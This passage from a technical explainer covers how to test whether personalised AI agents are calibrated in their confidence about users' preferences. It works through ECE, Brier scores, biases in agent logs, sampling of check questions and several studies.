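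A plan made in the morning is an explicit preference that may be out of date by the afternoon. PITCH therefore used the morning's conversation to choose its evening questions, and let the user say what had changed. One example question asks whether the user managed to finish the main paragraph of a literature review "as planned". This is sensible because the question uses the morning's plan without assuming that it still holds.

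In another, less careful example, the agent asks on a Saturday what enjoyable activity the user has planned. The agent is assuming that the user spends weekends on leisure, but a graduate student with a deadline may be planning to work. The mistake would do little harm, since the student can correct it, but an agent that blocked out Saturdays in the student's calendar would need better evidence.

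The students accepted some of PITCH's suggestions, negotiated over others, corrected its assumptions, and at times resisted. They also sometimes stopped engaging, even though they had agreed to join the study, whereas most of the simulated users in the benchmarks always keep answering. The main problems Abbas and colleagues identify are that the agent was too rigid, took its turn in the conversation too early, and promised more than it could do.

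The study can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Twelve graduate students are a small and unusual group, and PITCH acted as a coach, so the students could ignore bad advice with little harm. An agent that is too rigid about a plan is irritating in conversation, but it could do more damage if it were also cancelling meetings.

### What a company's own account can't establish

Scerri and colleagues described in detail their system's worst mistakes, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering otherwise. Users of a commercial assistant also depend heavily on what its developer chooses to publish.

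A help page can show that users are able to view, correct or delete what the assistant has stored about them, but not how much of it is right. Users correct only the mistakes they notice, so a low number of corrections may mean that the entries are accurate or that hardly anyone reads them. The list of entries may also be incomplete. If the assistant also searches old conversations, it could infer a preference again after the user has deleted it from the list.

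If a company publishes a rule that its assistant should confirm purchases before making them, the rule is good evidence of what the company wants. Finding out how often the assistant complies would require examining records of its purchases. The rule also doesn't define what counts as confirmation.

None of this shows whether the assistant's confidence is calibrated. If it writes "I think you prefer aisle seats", the user can't tell how often such statements are right.

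## How to test whether preference confidence is calibrated

To test whether an assistant is right 80% of the time when it is "80% confident", a developer first has to decide what counts as right. Suppose the assistant is 80% confident that a traveller wants a hotel near the venue, and books one. The developer could count the prediction as right if the traveller confirms the preference when asked, accepts the booking without correcting it, or still approves of it after the trip.

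Confirmation, acceptance and later endorsement can give different results. A traveller may say yes to "you like to be near the venue, don't you?" out of politeness, leave the booking alone because changing it is a nuisance, and wish on the second night that they had stayed somewhere quieter. Suppose an assistant is 80% confident in this preference for each of 100 travellers, and 80 confirm it, 90 leave the booking alone and 70 endorse the booking afterwards. The assistant looks calibrated if confirmation counts as right, underconfident if acceptance does, and overconfident if later endorsement does.

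The user's confirmation just before the decision is the closest match to what confidence describes, which is their preference in the present situation. Acceptance is much easier to collect but is weaker evidence. Later endorsement catches hasty answers, but it also reflects things unrelated to the recorded preference. For example, someone who regrets a hotel because the lift was broken may still want to be near the venue next time. A test should record all three separately.

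Even a user's direct answers are noisy, as the studies of repeated film ratings showed. A well-calibrated agent will therefore look overconfident about the preferences it is most sure of, unless the developer corrects for that noise.

### Reliability tables, calibration error and the Brier score

A *reliability table* sorts entries into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of entries that proved right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the table to one number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula as

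ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |share right in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of entries in bin m and N is the total. The *Brier score* needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the agent's confidence in entry i, and y_i is 1 if the entry proved right and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both measures. An agent that always assigns 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25.

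Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every prediction the overall success rate. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a *proper scoring rule*, so an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an agent assigns confidence p to every entry in a group and a share q of them are right, the group's Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is the penalty for miscalibration, and q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains even when p equals q.

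ECE is also unreliable with few answers. If a perfectly calibrated agent holds ten entries at 80%, the share that proves right will still differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, through chance. With 100 entries, the average difference is about 3 points.

### How 200 entries can look perfectly calibrated

As the first section showed, errors on stated and inferred entries can cancel out in the total. To see how that affects the scores and the agent's decisions, suppose an agent assigns 0.8 confidence to each of 200 entries. Half are recent stated preferences, of which users confirm 95. The other half are old inferred preferences, of which users confirm 65.

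| Entries | Number | Agent's confidence | Share confirmed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Recent explicit | 100 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 too low |
| Old inferred | 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 too high |

All 200 entries fall in the same bin, so the agent's underconfidence in the recent explicit entries cancels its overconfidence in the old inferred ones, and the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.160. If the agent used 0.95 for the explicit entries and 0.65 for the inferred ones, the ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 0.15 error in each group.

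The agent would also make better decisions. With the earlier payoffs (a gain of 10 for a right booking, a loss of 30 for a wrong one) and no chance to ask, it should act only above 75% confidence. With 0.8 confidence in every entry, it acts on all of them, gaining 1,600 and losing 1,200, an average of 2 per entry. With the corrected figures, it acts only on the recent explicit entries, gaining 950 and losing 150. That averages 4 per entry, counting the half it doesn't act on.

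AUROC, the chance that a right entry has higher confidence than a wrong one, measures how well confidence ranks the entries but not whether the confidence levels are accurate. It rises from 0.5 to 0.73 when the agent separates the groups, but it would also be 0.73 if the agent gave the two groups confidences of 0.99 and 0.90. With those confidences, the agent would still act on every entry.

Calibration tests need to group preference entries by both source (stated by the user or inferred by the agent) and age. Comparing only recent explicit entries with old inferred ones can't show which factor causes miscalibration, because the two groups differ in both. Testing old explicit and recent inferred entries as well will show whether the cause is the source, the age or the combination.

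### Why ordinary logs give the wrong answer

An assistant's log is an incomplete test of calibration because it mostly records outcomes for cases where the assistant acted. Suppose the assistant holds another 100 preference entries at 60% confidence, and 85 of them are right. If it never makes bookings based on these entries, the log has no outcomes to show that it was underconfident. If it asks the user about them instead, the log will contain answers for the doubtful entries and uncorrected bookings for the confident ones. A single calibration table would then count some entries as right because the user confirmed them and others because the user didn't correct a booking.

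The absence of a complaint doesn't confirm that a preference entry is right, either. Among the 100 old inferred entries, 35 are wrong. If users complain about only 20 of the resulting bookings, the log shows 80 bookings in 100 without a complaint, which matches the agent's confidence of 0.8 even though only 65 entries are right. A developer who knew that users report 20 of every 35 mistakes could calculate the true accuracy, but that reporting rate can't be determined from the log.

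Accepted defaults make the problem worse. In the earlier travel site example, 80% of customers bought the refundable fare when the site preselected it, but only 40% would have chosen it whether or not it was preselected. An agent that was 80% confident that each customer preferred refundable fares would look perfectly calibrated against those purchases, even though half of them depended on the preselection.

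### Randomly chosen check questions

Testers should pick some entries in the agent's preference model at random, whether or not the agent has acted on them, and ask the users about them. The questions should not reveal the agent's guess. "Which seat would you like on this flight?" is a better test than "An aisle seat again?", which a busy user can approve without thinking.

The agent can ask about some kinds of entry more often than others, as long as the developer knows how often it asks about each kind. Suppose it holds 5,000 recent explicit entries and 1,000 old inferred ones, and checks 100 of each. If users confirm 95 of the recent explicit entries and 65 of the old inferred ones, the raw average is 80%. But each recent explicit answer stands for 50 entries and each old inferred answer for only 10, so about 90% of all 6,000 entries are right.

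The results should list non-replies separately. If 60 out of 100 users answer and 54 of them confirm the entry, that is 90% of the replies, but the entry could be right for anywhere from 54% to 94% of all the users asked. The entry may well have been wrong for those who ignored the question, or they may not care about the subject.

Each question interrupts the user. At the earlier penalty of 1.5 per question, checking 200 entries loses 300. Correct confidence is worth an extra 2 per entry in the 200-entry case, so better decisions make up for that loss after 150 bookings. A single traveller can't supply enough answers, so the test has to pool answers from many people. A service with thousands of users can do this by asking each of them once or twice a year.

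A small sample of answers can also correct an estimate that covers many more entries. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) discusses methods that do this by combining a model's predictions about people with a validation sample of real responses. For example, an agent's average confidence over 10,000 entries might be 82%. If a random sample of 300 shows that the confirmed share is 7 points below the agent's average confidence in those 300, the corrected average is 75%. This can be more precise than using the 300 answers alone, but only if the agent's confidence helps predict which entries will be confirmed. The correction applies to an average, so each combination of source and age needs its own.

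### Testing again as preferences change

A calibrated agent has to keep learning to stay calibrated as preferences change. *PEARL* (2026) reversed simulated preferences to different degrees and compared models that kept learning with one that stopped. The model that stopped still made most of its predictions between 0.9 and 1.0 however severe the reversal, while the rewards it obtained levelled off at about 0.55. The models that kept learning stayed close to perfect calibration.

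Repeated checks can also measure how fast confidence should fade. The earlier formula, with a two-year half-life, gives a stated aisle-seat preference a 66% chance of being right after three years. If users confirm 80% of such entries, the half-life should be about five years instead. (This assumes that the developer has already allowed for noisy answers.)

Kaur, Dammu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, argue for testing personalised agents over several sessions with simulated users whose preferences evolve. In their shopping case study, agents carried feedback from one session into the next, but it didn't always match what the user wanted by then. Their framework scores relevance, diversity and novelty. A calibration test would also need to record the agent's confidence at each session and have a known answer to check it against.

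### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

So far we have assumed that the agent has a numerical confidence in each claim about a user. A language model doesn't supply these numbers by default, so a developer needs a way to get them.

| Source of the figure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number the model states | One extra request | May reflect the model's habits more than the evidence |
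| Agreement across repeated samples | Often 5 to 10 runs | All the runs can share one mistake |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's output probabilities, and a short fixed answer | Training for conversation tends to distort them |
| A separate model fitted to confirmations | Many past answers from users | Goes out of date, and may fail on new kinds of entry |

Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but the answer depends on how the request is phrased. Some models also give nearly the same number for everything. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended items existed in a shop's or service's catalogue. Average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 in every condition and varied more between models than between catalogues. Claude averaged about 73 and Mistral about 85. Whether such a model appeared overconfident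 or underconfident depended mainly on how accurate it was on that catalogue. Whether an item exists is a different question from whether a user would like it, but an agent that reported 85% confidence in every preference would have the same fault. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study across diverse tasks, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average.

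To measure agreement, a developer runs the model several times and counts how often it gives the same answer. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, says that 5 to 10 samples are typical and that computation rises in proportion to the number. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a variant that gives each run examples of a different person's preferences, so that the runs imitate a varied group of judges. This shows how much people might disagree, which is useful for setting a default, but agreement between runs can be badly misleading about a single user. If the conference organiser chose both of a traveller's hotels near the venue, ten runs that read those two bookings may all conclude that the traveller likes to be near the venue.

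Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to the next word or piece of a word. If the model has to answer only "yes" or "no", the developer can read off the probability of each and rescale them to add up to one. This is harder with longer answers, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "an aisle seat" and "on the aisle". Many commercial services don't provide these figures.

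A fitted model uses users' past answers to estimate how often each kind of entry is right. The simplest version is a lookup table that replaces the agent's confidence of 0.8 with 0.95 or 0.65, depending on the entry's source and age. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) presents a more elaborate model that keeps a range of possible tastes for each user and makes less extreme predictions when that range is wide. In most settings, its probabilities were better calibrated than those of a standard preference model. In principle, the advantage is greatest for users with little history, because a model that relies on a single best estimate can easily be overconfident about them.

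When an entry is based on two bookings, a fitted model can also output a range, such as 50% to 90%. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines separate errors for lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low. Checking both bounds can reveal ranges that are far too narrow, even when the agent is right on average.

Developers can't count on public reports to show which models are well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

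### Confidence in predictions about real individuals

Few studies have compared a model's confidence with the recorded preferences of real people. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) is an early example. Dong and colleagues gave language models a description of a person and two responses to a question, and asked which response the person preferred. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and 80 or more counted as high. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right on conversations rated by people in 75 countries and on answers to opinion surveys.

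| Data | High certainty | Low certainty | Share of predictions with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations | 91% | 70% | 12% |
| Opinion surveys | 80% | 60% | 16% |

GPT-4's stated certainty was informative, but it was rarely high enough to justify acting on a guess. GPT-3.5's stated certainty was useless on the surveys, where its predictions were right 57% of the time when it stated high certainty and 58% when it stated low certainty. It stated high certainty for nearly all its predictions, so an assistant that relied on that certainty would have acted almost every time.

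In another test on the surveys, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the least useful feature of each person. The number of high-certainty predictions fell from 480 to 10, as it should when the evidence disappears. On the rated conversations it fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those were still right. Perhaps one response in those pairs was better for almost anyone. If so, GPT-4 could predict the choice without knowing much about the person, and its certainty was little evidence of how well it understood them.

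Human judges had the same difficulty. On 300 survey cases, a majority vote of three people who read the descriptions was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. The descriptions evidently left out much of what mattered, so low confidence was appropriate. These models are old now. Also, splitting predictions at a certainty score of 80 only tests whether higher certainty goes with higher accuracy. A proper calibration test would compare each level of certainty with the success rate at that level.

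*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration using reactions to reader comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. For each of 783 people, a model received 3 to 72 of the person's earlier likes and dislikes and predicted the next one. The researchers tested two sizes of Ministral 3, an open model, before and after training it on the reactions of 3,247 other people. They compared the model's predictions with a baseline that used only the share of likes in the person's history.

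| Method | Right predictions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion parameters | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion parameters, after training | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 |

Before training, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost useless for spotting mistakes. Training raised the first average to 78% and lowered the second to 66%.

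A model can have a low ECE without having learned anything about individual people. About 61% of all the reactions were likes, so a program that always predicted a like with 61% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.24, better than the untrained models and the baseline on both measures. The trained models' much lower Brier scores, together with their accuracy, show that they had learned more than the overall rate of likes.

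This is the best evidence here that answers from other users can calibrate predictions about new ones, because nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. But it needed 57,185 training cases and covers only one family of models on one website. A like is also a choice in the moment, which the reader may not endorse later. Schwager and colleagues did not measure calibration separately by the age of the evidence, so an ECE of 0.006 could still hide errors that cancel out.

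### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

An agent that writes an entry and then rates it is judging its own work. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense isolated the effect of this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026). They showed six open models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with one proposed answer at a time, placed in either the model's side of the conversation or the user's. They then used three methods to ask the models how likely the answer was to be correct.

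| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence when the answer was its own | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.26 |

The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, though the model hadn't chosen it, and the model's confidence in that option rose. Only one of the four could be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same bias, which ranged from 8 to 22 points depending on the method.

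Training for conversation caused more miscalibration than the chat format did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that it made them more accurate but raised their expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average. Using the chat format with the trained models added about 0.03.

Their remedy is to present the model's answer as if it came from the user, then ask for confidence. This needs no retraining and suits questions with objective answers, the only kind they tested. It would be risky for preferences, because if the agent moves its guess "prefers hotels near the venue" into the user's side of the conversation, the model may treat it as a statement by the user, which would be strong evidence that it is true. A safer version would present the guess, along with the two bookings behind it, as a note by an unnamed third party. Nobody seems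 to have tested that, so a developer would have to check it against users' answers. MirageBench's self-audits are another reason not to rely on a model's rating of its own entries.

### A rubric for conflicts that memory can't settle

Some benchmarks score how an agent expresses confidence without comparing any probability with an outcome. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, released one in August 2026 called TANGLE. Its 541 cases involve 40 invented people whose stored memories conflict in a way that the agent can't resolve from what it has:

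- The preference depends on the situation, and the request doesn't mention the situation. For example, someone cycles to nearby places but takes public transport to unfamiliar ones, and doesn't say where they are going.
- The user's behaviour keeps changing back and forth, as with a person who repeatedly adopts and abandons an exercise routine.
- Sources disagree, as when an official record contradicts what the user says.

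Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. When a preference depends on the situation, a reply scores 0 for confidence if it gives one definite recommendation as though the situation were known, 2 if it commits to one option but mentions the relevant uncertainty, and 4 if it gives advice for each of the main situations.

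None of the five models tested reached an average of 15 out of 20, even when given all the relevant memories. They were better at noticing conflicts than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question. The gap was widest for changing behaviour, where the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but 0.7 to 1.0 for confidence and about 0.7 for asking. A model could recount that a user had dropped three exercise routines, then recommend a fourth as if the user would stick to it.

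Yang and colleagues retested three models, having each one choose how to respond (commit, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer or suggest a reversible trial) before writing its reply. All three got better marks for confidence, but the benefit varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved little overall because it asked for less of the missing information.

The rubric's "confidence calibration" mark doesn't measure whether the agent's confidence is calibrated. If 95% of the cyclist's trips are to nearby places, a calibrated agent would be 95% confident in cycling. If only half are, it would be 50% confident. The reply "cycle if it's nearby, otherwise take the bus" gets full marks in both cases. To test calibration, a researcher would have to collect many such requests, record the agent's probability for each, and find out where the users were going. TANGLE has no such outcomes because every case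 in it is built to have no single answer.

The marks also depend on judgement. Two people who scored the same replies gave identical marks 59% of the time and were within one point 86% of the time. Like STALE, the benchmark can't penalise needless doubt, because every case contains a conflict. The rubric is still useful because users read an agent's words and rarely see a probability, so a reply that sounds certain about an unsettled matter can mislead them even if the agent's internal probability is well calibrated.

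### A protocol that scores confidence and behaviour separately

An agent can know that a preference is doubtful and act on it regardless, as the tests with outdated preferences showed. One overall score would hide whether the fault lay in the agent's confidence or in what it did with it. The following procedure keeps them apart:

1. Write each entry as a claim that one answer can settle, such as "wants an aisle seat on Tuesday's flight". Record the agent's confidence and the entry's source, age and scope before asking anyone.
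2. Draw entries at random from every combination of source and age, including entries the agent hasn't acted on. Put a neutral question to the users, and ask some of them again soon afterwards to measure noise. Keep all the answers from the agent until the test is over.
3. For each combination, compare average confidence with the share confirmed, and calculate the Brier score. Compare that score with what the agent would have got by giving every entry the past success rate for its combination.
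4. Give the agent decisions that depend on the same entries, some where a mistake is minor and some where it is serious. Record whether it acts, asks, suggests or waits, and use the users' answers to calculate the payoff.
5. Compare what the agent did with what the decision formula recommends at the agent's own confidence.

The table applies this to the 200 entries, again with a gain of 10, a loss of 30 and no chance to ask.

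| Agent | Confidence (recent explicit, old inferred) | Acts on | Brier score | Payoff per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80 | Everything | 0.160 | 2 |
| B | 0.95, 0.65 | Everything | 0.1375 | 2 |
| C | 0.95, 0.65 | Recent explicit only | 0.1375 | 4 |
| D | 0.80, 0.80 | Recent explicit only | 0.160 | 4 |

Agents A and B get the same payoff but need different fixes. A acts on its confidence, but that confidence is wrong, so the developer should correct it. B's confidence is already right, but B ignores it, so improving its calibration wouldn't help.

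Agent D has the wrong confidence but does well, perhaps because its designers told it never to act on inferred preferences. But if a mistake loses only 2, D's rule earns 4.7 per entry, while acting on everything earns 7.6. So step 4 needs some decisions where a mistake would be minor and some where it would be serious.

When the agent is allowed to ask questions, the developer should subtract a penalty from the payoff for each one, and should vary that penalty because nobody knows exactly how much an interruption bothers a given user. The developer should count unauthorised actions separately, so that a high payoff elsewhere can't make up for them.

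Evaluators can test the agent's wording the same way. If users confirm 95% of the entries that the agent introduces with "you prefer" and 65% of those it introduces with "I think you prefer", users can take the hedge as a sign that an entry is less likely to be right. If the two figures are the same, the hedge doesn't help users judge which entries are right. Evaluators can then use a rubric like TANGLE's to judge whether the reply also explains what the answer depends on.

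After the trip, the developer can ask the same users whether they were happy with the choice and record their replies in a separate column. The developer needs to repeat the test periodically, and whenever they replace the language model or the memory system, because a new model may assign a different confidence to the same evidence.
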